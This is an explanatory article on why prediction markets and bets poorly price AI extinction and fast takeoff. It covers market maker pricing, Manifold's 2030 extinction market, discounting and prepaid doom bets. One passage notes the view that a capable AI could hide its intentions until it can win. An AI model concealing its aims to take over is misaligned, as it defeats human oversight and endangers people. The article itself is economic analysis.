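# Why prediction markets struggle to price existential risk and fast AI takeoff

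## How prediction markets form prices, and what the AI extinction markets show

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as an election result or an interest-rate cut. A YES share pays 1 unit of currency if the event happens and nothing if it does not; a NO share does the reverse. Someone, often the person who wrote the question, eventually rules on what happened. This ruling is called the resolution, and the site then pays the holders of the winning shares. Until then, shares trade at prices between 0 and 1. Journalists, researchers and bettors commonly read the price of a YES share as the probability of the event, so they take a price of 0.30 to mean a 30% chance.

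Manifold, a site where any user can open a market, hosts several extinction markets on whether AI will kill all or nearly all humans by a stated date. Related questions concern fast takeoff, a passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI within days to months, too quick for institutions to adjust. Forum writers and economists argue that the usual reading of the price fails for both events, for reasons that begin with what moves a price.

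### Why a price moves

On Manifold, traders buy YES and NO shares from an automated market maker, a program that will always sell either kind. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains how the program sets prices. It holds a reserve of y YES shares and n NO shares and quotes a YES price of n/(n + y). When a trader spends x on YES shares, the program creates x new shares of each kind, adds them to the reserves, and gives the trader just enough YES shares to return the product of the two reserves to its old value. The reserves then hold fewer YES shares and more NO shares than before, so the YES price rises.

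Suppose the program holds 1,000 YES shares and 1,000 NO shares, so the price is 50%, and a trader who puts the chance at 70% spends 100 on YES. She receives about 191 shares, at an average of 0.52 each. By her own estimate they are worth 134, an expected gain of 34. Her purchase raises the price to just under 55%, which gives anyone who thinks the chance is 50% a reason to buy NO and push the price back down. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, even cautious traders bet whenever their estimate differs from the price, though they bet less.

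Reading the result as a probability depends on four conditions. The trader must be able to use her winnings, since she counted each winning share at full value. The wait must be short, or the return she could earn elsewhere reduces the 34. Enough money must be at stake to make research worthwhile and let well-informed people outweigh the rest. Both sides must expect a clear ruling. An election market meets all four conditions reasonably well. An extinction market fails the first outright for anyone holding YES and has trouble meeting the others.

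### Dollars, mana and points

Most trading on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known real-money sites, is on sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) put sports alone at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and the three categories together at over 80% of Polymarket's. It also found a few dozen markets on AI, with $25 million in volume on questions about which lab will have the top model on a given date. None of the AI markets it describes is about extinction, though such a broad survey could have missed a small one.

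US law does not obviously prohibit AI extinction markets. The law firm Milbank explains in *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, may bar an event contract that involves unlawful conduct, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a new rule on how it makes that finding, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule creates a 90-day review and bans nothing automatically, although the CFTC expects to reject nearly every contract that settles directly on terrorism, assassination or war, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). It takes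 effect 60 days after official publication.

Human extinction is not on the list. A contract on it would seem to fall under the review only if its settlement depended on a listed activity, such as a war started by AI systems. The CFTC would then weigh the contract's value for hedging and price discovery against, among other things, doubts about whether anyone could settle it properly. An extinction contract would do badly on both. The more likely obstacle is that nobody expects to make money by offering one. In the comments on a 2023 post by Manifold's staff, *Manifold predicted the AI extinction statement*, a defender of the site's extinction market conceded that it "would obviously never work if real money was on the line".

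Manifold runs on mana, a play currency that users can buy but cannot turn back into dollars. During Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment, in 2023 and 2024, a dollar bought 100 mana, and users could donate their winnings to charity at the same rate. Users cared enough about the donation rate that when Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut that rate tenfold, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in the following week. Users' other incentives are rankings and public accuracy statistics.

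Metaculus, which commentators often mention alongside prediction markets, is a forecasting site rather than a market. According to AI Impacts, forecasters submit probabilities, the site scores them on accuracy, and a model combines the submissions into a "community prediction", giving some forecasters more weight than others. Forecasters don't trade, so they don't have to tie up capital or find a counterparty. But a forecaster who gives extinction a high probability still cannot collect the points for being right.

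### The record of the 2030 market

The most heavily traded extinction market is Manifold's "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?" Accrue's *Manifold Markets*, a mid-2026 listing of the site's largest markets, lists it at 5%, with 1,105 traders and a volume of 7.3 million mana. At 100 mana to the dollar, that is about $73,000, close to the median of $82,000 that Asterisk found for risk-monitoring markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. But volume counts every trade, so the amount at stake at any one time could be much smaller.

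The price used to be far higher. In mid-2023, the market's defender described it as "fairly stable at 25%" in the comments on the Manifold staff post. The 2024 essay *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, whose author works on a rival play-money site, recalled a Manifold market that had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30% about a year earlier.

Some of that fall is due to the time remaining, which shrank from six and a half years in mid-2023 to three and a half in mid-2026. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 25% over the longer period adds up to about 14% over the shorter one. The further drop from 14% to 5% needs another explanation. Traders may have become less worried, or a few of them may have bought or sold heavily, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

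Forecasts on similar questions differ widely, which does not inspire much confidence. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, also from mid-2026, shows a related market on extinction by AI before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders. On Metaculus, lbiii (2024) asked nearly the same question in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and by late 2025 its 76 forecasters put the chance at 2%. The wording and dates differ slightly, but it is hard to attribute a sevenfold gap to wording.

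Manifold's own prices showed a plainer inconsistency. Its market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* covers extinction from any cause, including AI, so its price should never be lower than that of the AI-only question, but at one point it was. A trader could have bought YES on the broad question and NO on the narrow one for a total of less than 1, and been owed at least 1 whatever happened. In an election market, someone would have made that trade within minutes. The creator of the broad market was unsurprised, and said that the incentives that make prediction markets accurate work against them on existential risk. He also admitted that he could not promise to carry out a YES resolution.

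### Thin trading and large holders

Traders who correct a wrong price can win only the money that others have put in. In the market with 1,000 shares of each kind, suppose enthusiasts spend 500 on YES and drive the price to 69%. Under the formula, all the NO buyers together can then win at most 1,500, which is the enthusiasts' 500 plus the 1,000 that the market maker started with. This limit holds however certain or wealthy they are. Their return also shrinks as they push the price down. Sceptics who move it from 69% to 5% must put up about 3,700 to win about 1,270. If they believe the true figure is 2%, moving the price there means adding about 2,640 to win another 87, a return of 3% that they would wait years for on an extinction market. A price of 5% may therefore mean little more than that nobody found the remaining correction worth the trouble.

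In a market with little liquidity, even a trade of a few dollars can shift the price noticeably. The Manifold staff post describes a May 2023 market on whether another well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders with no inside knowledge bid the price down from 50% to 10%. A user who worked on AI kept buying YES, and bets of around 300 mana ($3) produced visible spikes on the chart until others pushed the price back down. The statement did appear. Several buyers had known about it in advance, and one of them raised the price from 59% to 92% minutes before the organisers announced it. So a thin play-money market can reveal real information, provided that someone has it and can profit from it soon.

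Many of the smaller extinction-related markets are even thinner. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* showed a 5% chance with seven traders and 605 mana. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had nine traders, and Anthropic led at 55%. Both markets have too few traders for these percentages to deserve any attention.

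The 2030 market, by contrast, has more than a thousand traders and is one of the busiest on the site. Its trouble has more to do with who holds the mana and why they bet. Its defender in 2023 said his main worry was the number of YES shares held by one user, Catnee. A large balance is also a doubtful sign of skill, because users can buy mana and the site gives it out for taking part. A user who cares about AI risk can spend mana to keep the price where she thinks the public should see it, and she loses only mana, which she can't use for living expenses. On the other side, a commenter on the 2026 essay *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* had seen people explain their bets against extinction as "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

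This is why a commenter called a set of AI doom markets by the Manifold user Kendiukhov "mana-weighted polls". A user who stakes 100,000 mana counts for far more than one who stakes 1,000, and neither has much to gain from being right. Scrooge McDuck likewise wrote in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that these markets "trade more like opinion polls". Even the market's defender in 2023 argued that the price was reasonably representative of what Manifold's users believed, which describes a poll of a self-selected group.

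### How far Manifold's accuracy carries over

Manifold's prices are still well calibrated on ordinary questions. Rasooly and Rozzi note that markets priced near 40% have resolved YES about 40% of the time. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 6,272 Manifold markets on external events such as elections and technology releases. The markets' average final price was 42.8%, and 41.9% resolved YES. The paper also reviews earlier research, which found play-money markets about as accurate as real-money markets on sports and somewhat less accurate on other events.

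But the median market in that sample closed 33 days after it opened, and by the end more than four in five were priced below 20% or above 80%, often presumably because the answer was already nearly clear. The sample also included only markets that had resolved. An extinction market runs for years with no early answer, and a YES outcome would leave nobody to record it in the calibration data. Good results on month-long questions are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of extinction markets.

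Rasooly and Rozzi's own experiment is more direct evidence, because it tested whether traders correct a price that has moved for no reason. They randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. They bought YES in one group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought NO in another until it fell by five, and left the third alone. Each trade cost at most 200 mana, about $2. If other traders had known what the prices ought to be, the ten-point gap between the first two groups should have closed quickly. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days.

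Prices recovered least in markets with a below-average number of traders, where 17% of the shift had reversed after a week, compared with 33% in busier markets. Where Metaculus carried the same question, giving traders an outside estimate to check against, 47% had reversed, compared with 23% elsewhere. Both differences fall just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold, but they match the study's model, in which a random push lasts longest when traders use the price itself as a guide. That seems to describe extinction questions, on which nobody has a track record to consult. In a smaller follow-up on markets whose currency users could redeem for dollars, prices again recovered only in part.

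Rasooly and Rozzi excluded every market due to resolve after 2025 from their main experiment. They reasoned that very long-run markets, such as those resolving in 2030, may be relatively easy to manipulate and have few counterparts on other sites.

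## Why a winning bet on extinction or sudden takeoff is worth so little

A trader who buys YES on an extinction market will be dead if she wins. If she wins on a takeoff market, she may be alive but so rich that the payout hardly matters, or the site may have stopped paying anyone. A single number, L, can represent all of this. It is the value to her of a unit of money if the event happens, divided by its value if the event doesn't happen.

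### The highest price a believer should pay

Suppose the trader gives the event a probability p, and a YES share costs q. If the event happens she gains 1 − q, and each unit of that gain is worth L to her. If it does not happen she loses q at full worth. Buying makes sense only if

p(1 − q)L > (1 − p)q,

which rearranges to

q < pL / (pL + 1 − p).

When L is 1, the limit is simply p, and the usual reading of the price holds. If p is 50% and L is 0.01, the limit is 0.005/0.505, or about 1 cent on a share that pays a dollar. If shares trade at 2 cents, this trader should sell them, even though she thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction. The sale earns her 2 cents if people survive. If they don't, it costs her 98 cents that she values at about 1 cent. If L is 0, she shouldn't buy at any price.

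| Her probability | Limit at L = 1 | Limit at L = 0.1 | Limit at L = 0.01 | Limit at L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 cents | 1.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 0 |
| 50% | 50 cents | 9.1 cents | 1.0 cent | 0 |
| 90% | 90 cents | 47 cents | 8.3 cents | 0 |

These limits assume that she would otherwise have saved her stake, in which case extinction would have made it worthless too. If she would otherwise have spent it on something she enjoys, the limit falls to pL, or half a cent in the example.

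Running the formula backwards to recover a trader's belief from the price can produce almost any answer, because nobody observes L and it differs from one trader to the next. If a believer's limit is 5 cents, her probability is about 10% if L is 0.5, 34% if L is 0.1, and 84% if L is 0.01. The market price also need not be any believer's limit. People who think extinction is nearly impossible and people who think it likely but can't use the money both end up on the NO side. The LessWrong essay *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi have no markets on human extinction, because everyone could buy NO and nobody would be left to collect from those who were wrong.

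The same essay shows that the distortion also affects markets that aren't about extinction. Suppose a share pays $1 if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, and a roll of 1 kills everyone, which cancels all bets. The chance of winning is 50%, but the share is worth 60 cents because three of the five rolls that people survive are winners. In general, if extinction cancels all bets, a trader should value a $1 share at the probability of the event given that humanity survives.

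For takeoff, the effect is usually the opposite. Suppose a trader puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40%, thinks half of such takeoffs would kill everyone, and sees no other threat to humanity. Humanity then survives in 80 of 100 cases, and 20 of those 80 include a takeoff, so she should pay at most 25 cents. The formula gives the same figure with L at 0.5, since L is an average over the ways a takeoff could go.

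### Takeoffs that leave people alive

That calculation assumed that money keeps its full value in the good half of the cases, which it may not. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make this assumption in their essay on interest rates as evidence about AI timelines. In their model, the economy grows by 30% a year after AI arrives safely, against 1.8% without it. After two years, people would be about 1.6 times as rich as they would have been without AI. L is then about 0.6, and a trader who expects takeoff at even odds can pay up to 38 cents. That is noticeably below 50 cents, but not low enough to make the market useless. If takeoff made everyone ten times as rich before the market paid, the limit would be 9 cents.

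Someone who expects AI to take her job without giving her a share of the new wealth has an L above 1. She should pay more for a takeoff contract than her probability of takeoff alone would justify, because the payout works as insurance. If she thinks takeoff is 50% likely and a dollar would matter three times as much to her after it as it would otherwise, a contract that pays $1 is worth 75 cents to her. So a market could price takeoff too high or too low, depending on who trades and how they expect the gains to spread.

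A sudden takeoff could also stop a correct bet from paying out. The site might close, or whoever resolves the question might take years to recognise what had happened. For example, an AI might be vastly superhuman in 2027 but work quietly on harder and harder tasks, so that it doesn't meet the question's criteria until 2030. Anyone who bet that takeoff would happen before 2029 would be right but still lose. If a correct bet has only a 50% chance of paying out in time, the highest sensible price halves, from 38 cents to 19 in the example above. Careful wording can reduce this risk, but it can't guarantee that the site will keep working normally through a takeoff.

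### Selling before the end

A trader can sell a share before the market resolves. She could buy YES at 5 cents, wait for other people to become frightened, and sell at 60. Suppose she thinks extinction has a 50% chance of happening, and w is the chance that, if it does, it will come slowly enough for her to sell at that price and spend the money. Ignoring any sale she might make if humanity survives, she can expect to receive 30w cents, so buying at 5 cents is worthwhile if w is above one in six. But w is zero in an overnight takeover, because she would have no time to sell and spend the money.

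A trader who plans to sell her bet at 60 cents before it resolves has to find a buyer. Suppose an asset pays $100 one day after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that either kills everyone or makes everyone so rich that money stops mattering. The payout is useless to whoever owns the asset on the last day, so nobody who understands this will buy it then. That makes it worthless the day before too, and the same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, runs back to the present. An asset that paid $100 on an equally uncertain date in an ordinary world would hold its value, because a patient investor could wait for the money. Waiting for this payout is pointless, so anyone who buys the asset today can only hope to resell it to someone who overvalues it.

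In practice, nobody knows which day will be the last, and people disagree about the risk, so the price needn't be zero. But the trader is then betting on other people's opinions rather than on extinction. The price can also fall. Anyone who bought YES in Manifold's 2030 market in mid-2023 had lost four-fifths of their stake on paper by mid-2026.

Yet people who expect powerful AI soon do make money from that belief, chiefly by owning shares in AI companies. Yglesias (2026), writing in his newsletter Slow Boring, reports that the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as buying Nvidia, and that it paid off well. This is consistent with the backward induction, which assumes that money becomes useless when the event arrives. Investors in AI shares give some probability to futures where property survives and a stake in a chip maker still has value.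 Each advance in AI also raises the companies' expected sales, so investors can sell their shares at a profit years before any takeoff. Their gains are evidence that they foresaw progress in AI, but very weak evidence about extinction, since a share in Nvidia pays nothing extra if everyone dies.

Whether a pessimist can profit in the same way depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI causes growing damage over several years, prices have time to react and she has time to spend what she makes. The economist Tyler Cowen relies on this in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) when he tells worried people to buy out-of-the-money put options, which are rights to sell shares at a price well below today's. These are cheap and pay heavily in a crash. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them while keeping other investments in shares because, he argues, most bad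 scenarios involve a visible catastrophe before everyone dies.

Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real risk that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and would be pointless if everyone died. Cowen's options would pay off in a third case, a crash with survivors. They are good value only to someone who thinks such a crash is more likely than option sellers do, and a person who fears extinction may not think that.

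Another critic told Cowen that by the time anyone worried about a takeover, AI systems would already control all infrastructure. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replies that the critic is already worried. He asks why the evidence would persuade nobody else if it is going to accumulate, and how the critic can be so confident now if it isn't. This is a fair challenge to anyone whose fears rest on visible trends such as cyberattacks. It has less force against someone who expects a capable AI to hide its intentions until it can win, since on that view the decisive evidence arrives too late to trade on.

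Chow and colleagues accept that an overnight takeover would leave the market no time to correct, but they reply that an investor who refuses to bet for this reason must believe in a specific story of fast takeoff and also doubt that markets absorb information well. Believers in fast takeoff plainly meet the first requirement. The second is easier to meet than it sounds, because a trader profits from a correction only if other people come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money, and people seldom agree on what will happen in two or three years. A professional who makes the trade may also lose her job if she is wrong, and she collects no bonus even if she is right.

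### Paying the pessimist first

Prepaid bets avoid the problem by reversing the order of payment. The person who expects survival pays at the start, and the person who expects extinction repays the money with a premium if the world is still there. The pessimist can spend the money before any catastrophe, and the optimist is owed money only if people survive to pay and collect it.

The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 in 2017 and receives $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under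 their control to end the world, though he would probably not be alive to collect.

A larger bet followed in 2024. Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development and that Greg Colbourn supports (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation of his choice, €20,000 plus inflation. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn had said that human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Colbourn has since made a smaller bet with Caplan (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

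| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid on survival, before inflation | Deadline for the world to end | Real yearly cost to the pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 1, 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 1, 2030 | At least 19% |

The terms of a bet on extinction depend on interest rates and trust as well as on the chance of extinction, so a doubled repayment does not necessarily imply even odds of doom. Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to pay at about 50%, which made his expected repayment about €10,000, the amount he received. Grilo assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, or 20% over the life of the bet, so he needed only a 60% chance of receiving the €20,000. He put that chance at 90%. Someone who trusted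 Colbourn completely could have put the chance of extinction by 2028 at 30% and still expected to profit from taking Grilo's side.

### Loans, collateral and trust

A pessimist choosing between a bank loan and a bet that pays her upfront would owe nothing on either if the world ended. She should therefore choose the one with the smaller repayment if the world survives, however likely she thinks extinction is. Caplan says much the same of his first bet, which he regards as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

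On cost alone, the bets look worse for the pessimist than an ordinary loan. Yudkowsky would have owed $213 in 2030 on a 13-year loan of $100 at 6%. The $200 he owes Caplan is adjusted for inflation, and at 2% a year it would come to about $259. Few banks, though, would make an unsecured loan for 13 years with nothing due until the end. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about €15,000 four years later.

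Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose the collateral. Even so, over the life of the bet he would owe about €14,200 at 10%, or about €16,700 at 15%, both well below €20,000 plus inflation. His better answer was that he wanted mainly to show publicly how serious he was, rather than to borrow cheaply, and that he thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same donation in 2028. Those are sensible reasons to make the bet, but it is a worse guide to his probability because he was also paying for publicity.

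A second objection is that if Colbourn locks away €20,000 to guarantee repayment, he has given up the use of €20,000 to direct €10,000 to PauseAI, when he could have donated €10,000 of his own and kept the rest. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, since he saw an even chance that the world would survive, and that he expected his investments to more than double in that case. Someone in his position can repay from those savings, but a pessimist without them has to find a lender willing to rely on future income.

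The lender has reason to worry about being repaid. A person who expects the world to end within four years has little selfish reason to protect her reputation beyond that, and an altruist might decide that the money would do more good if she spent it on preventing doom. Colbourn rejected that attitude and offered his public reputation as security, but conceded that he couldn't expect others to take his word. He had looked for firmer security, but had heard that a contract using his house as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable. An escrow account would tie up the money, and an automated cryptocurrency contract would need far more collateral than the bet was worth. Grilo was reassured partly by Colbourn's altruistic motives, and by his own expectation that Colbourn would be no more worried at the end of 2027 than he was in 2024.

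So the safer the bet is for the lender, the less it helps the pessimist. This helps explain why prepaid bets are rare and mostly small. Caplan says nobody else tried to make Yudkowsky's bet with him until Colbourn did in 2026. Prepaid bets are also hard to turn into a market. Unlike a YES share, which is worth the same whoever holds it, a promise to repay is only as good as the person who made it, so strangers can't easily trade it at a common price.

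Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who once put the chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 at around 50%, agrees that a cheap loan is better than a prepaid bet, but says he doesn't much need the money. He needs knowledge and capable people working on the problem, and he doubts that he can buy either. He suggested trading labour instead. People who expect slower progress would act on his timelines for five years, and he would then act on theirs. This would suit his needs better than cash, but it seems hard to enforce.

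### Should pessimists borrow heavily?

Caplan draws a harsher conclusion from the scarcity of such bets, suspecting that people who won't act on their fears don't fully believe them. He has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thinks anyone who took the view seriously would. Cowen challenges pessimists over put options rather than debt, but he has the same suspicion.

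Chow and colleagues argue that if you think humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year, a $10 loan at zero interest costs you $5 in expectation, and borrowing is attractive at any rate below 100%. Unlike a bet on market prices, borrowing works even if extinction is sudden. They suggest that worried philanthropists could borrow now to fund AI safety work.

That example involves a small loan, but Caplan's challenge involves a massive one. A borrower who spends the money has to live on less while she repays it if she turns out to be wrong. Suppose she has $40,000 to live on this year, will have another $40,000 next year if the world survives, and can borrow at zero interest. As before, a dollar matters half as much to her when she has twice as many. If she puts the chance of extinction before next year at 10%, she should borrow about $2,100. At 50%, she should borrow about $13,300.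 The loan becomes massive only when she is nearly certain. At 99%, it is about $39,200, nearly all of next year's income. Interest would lower all three figures, and a real lender would probably refuse the last loan.

Caplan's test is therefore reasonable for people who say that doom is all but certain and very close. Many worried people think it is much less likely or further off, and for them a modest response is right, such as spending slightly more or repaying cheap debt more slowly. Kokotajlo did roughly that when he left his family's student loans unpaid and financed a car over the longest term available instead of paying cash.

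## How long waits distort prices, and whether interest or loans correct them

A sceptic who buys NO on an extinction market can spend her winnings if she is right, but she has to wait for them. If the market runs to 2030, the site holds her stake for about three years. Her opportunity cost is about 12 cents per dollar staked, the interest she would have earned in a savings account at 4% a year.

The discount factor, D, expresses the same cost as today's price of a sure dollar paid at a later date. At 4% a year, a dollar due in three years is worth 1/1.04³, or about 89 cents, so D is 0.89.

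### The range of prices at which nobody trades

Suppose a trader puts the chance of the event at p, holds her shares until resolution, and values money equally whatever happens. A YES share is worth pD to her today, so she should buy one only if the price is below pD. If YES costs q, a NO share costs 1 − q and is worth (1 − p)D to her. She should buy NO only if

q > 1 − (1 − p)D.

At any price between these two limits, she does better leaving her money in the bank. Page and Clemen (2013) derived an equivalent no-trade range in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* The range is always 1 − D wide, so its width depends on the wait and the interest rate but not on the trader's beliefs.

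If everyone believes that an event has a 1% chance and money earns 4% elsewhere, the limits are:

| Wait | D | YES is worth buying below | NO is worth buying when YES is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.96 | 0.96 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 3 years | 0.89 | 0.89 cents | 12 cents |
| 10 years | 0.68 | 0.68 cents | 33 cents |
| 73 years (to 2100) | 0.057 | 0.06 cents | 94 cents |

A price of 10 cents can persist with three years to go, even if every trader knows it is ten times too high. Almost any price can persist if the deadline is 2100.

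For an unlikely event, the range leaves far more room for error above the true figure than below it, though it doesn't determine where the price will settle. Traders can profit by buying YES if someone pushes the three-year price down to half a cent, but nobody gains by pushing it back down if an enthusiast raises it to 10 cents, so the price can drift upwards.

Manifold's 2030 market stood at 5% in mid-2026. A trader who was certain that humanity would survive could have earned about 1.5% a year by buying NO and waiting. The same trade on the related market for 2100, at 14%, could have earned her about 0.2% a year. Mana can't go into a savings account, but a good trader can bet it on questions that resolve next month.

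The upper limit also falls as the deadline approaches, from 12 cents three years before it to 4.8 cents one year before it. The market price of extinction can therefore fall by more than half even if no one becomes less worried.

These limits assume that traders hold until resolution. A sceptic who expected the YES price to fall within weeks could buy NO and sell it after the fall. But she would be relying on other sceptics to push the price down, and they face the same long wait.

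### Long waits and worthless winnings

Lock-up lets the YES price in an extinction market drift up, while winners' inability to use the money pushes it down. Both effects matter for a trader to whom money is worth nothing after extinction. She never buys YES. A NO share and a savings account are valuable to her only if people survive, so she compares how much each would leave her with in that case. With three years until the market resolves and savings earning 4% a year, NO leaves her with more if the YES price is above 11 cents.

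That comparison does not depend on her own estimate of the risk. In a market of only such traders, the price could be anywhere from 0 to 11 cents, whether they all put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or at 50%. For a market running to 2100, the range is 0 to 94 cents. There is no reason to expect the upward and downward errors to cancel out, and the price doesn't show which is larger.

### The bias in real markets

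In theory, long waits bias the prices of ordinary events towards 50%. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, attributed this to the different amounts the two sides must stake. At a price of 20 cents, a trader who thinks YES is 2 cents too cheap buys it for 20 cents and expects to gain 2, a return of 10%. A trader who thinks YES is 2 cents too expensive buys NO for 80 cents and expects the same gain, a return of 2.5%. If savings would earn 5% over the wait, only the first trader bets, so the price rises. Above 50 cents, NO costs less than YES, so the same effect pushes the price down. The difference in stakes is largest at extreme prices. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* notes that at a price of 2%, a NO holder needs about 50 times as much capital as a YES holder.

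Page and Clemen found that prices in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade tended to be too close to 50 cents. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. A trader who bought every contract priced above 50 cents and sold every contract priced below it would have earned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data, but a discount rate of 25% a year would have eliminated the gain.

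This pattern could also arise because traders know less about distant events, or because some people like to bet on long shots. The wait alone does not explain why political markets had a much stronger bias than the others. Prices very close to 0 and 1 looked well calibrated, although the model predicts that nobody should trade at them. Page and Clemen suggest that the people still trading at those prices may be gamblers, or people who want the price itself to send a message. Extinction markets trade at such prices and attract such people. But the average Intrade market in the sample lasted 205 days and the longest less than two years, so good calibration at extreme prices there is weak evidence that a market running to 2030 will be well calibrated.

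*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) tried to isolate the cost of waiting by studying bets that were almost sure to win. On Polymarket, NO on "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded at around 96 cents for months. A NO buyer would have earned about 4.2%, roughly what she could have earned elsewhere. Because a YES and a NO share together cost about a dollar, the discount on NO left YES at about 4 cents, which made the Second Coming look 4% likely.

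Gebele and Matthes collected contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days, leaving out those that later reversed sharply. For each length of wait until resolution, they assumed that the highest prices reflected the least real doubt, and treated the remaining gap to a dollar as the discount for waiting. The implied return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how high a price they used. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the gap between prices and outcomes grew with the wait, and adjusting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that growth. At those rates of return, an event that everyone thought impossible could trade at 3 to 6 cents one year before the contract resolves.

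The result held up when the discount was estimated on some events and applied to others. But the method leaves out contracts that later reversed, where the doubters were right, so it may count some reasonable caution as part of the discount. The implied return also includes compensation for the risk that the platform fails or resolves the contract wrongly.

### A simulated test

Real markets rarely allow a clean comparison between short and long waits, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) used 400 simulated ones. Each had ten traders, all run on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. The traders did not know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%, but each saw 200 random draws from it. After ten rounds of trading, they could invest their leftover cash at a safe 4% a year or in a riskier asset with an expected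 return of 10%. Maresca varied whether the event was four days or two years away, and whether open positions earned interest at the safe rate.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Four days, interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |

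Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error, whereas an extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the added error and brought back most of the money that the longer wait had kept out of the market.

The effect on participation is large and clear, but the effect on accuracy depends on how the price is measured. The 0.72-point figure measures the size of errors in either direction, so it doesn't show that prices moved towards 50%. When Maresca replaced the last traded price with the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, the effect shrank to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant.

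Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, but part of the difference comes from what each study measured. Page and Clemen's gaps of 5 to 7 points include every source of bias, whereas Maresca gave traders equally good information in all four conditions and measured only the error added by the wait. The small error is also compatible with the no-trade range. For a 5% event two years away, with savings earning 8% over the period, the range runs from 4.6 to 12 cents, so a price of 5 cents can last as easily as one of 11 cents.

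Maresca's traders all began with good evidence and had no reason to push the price away from it. On an extinction market, some traders do have such a reason, and nobody has 200 draws to consult. Rasooly and Rozzi's random pushes to Manifold prices, more than half of which remained after 60 days, are a better guide to such a market. Maresca suggests that interest could help here too, because a market with more money in it is harder to manipulate.

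### Interest on open positions

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money sites, already pay interest on bets. Kalshi announced in *Great deal. Bad graphic design* that it would pay 4.05% a year on cash and open positions from October 10, 2024. It has since lowered the rate to 3.50%, for customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket followed in September 2025 with 4% on selected markets, to "keep long-term pricing accurate", according to its page *What are we doing?* The crypto news site blocmates reported in *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* that the first markets to qualify included the 2028 US presidential election and leadership changes in Russia and China.

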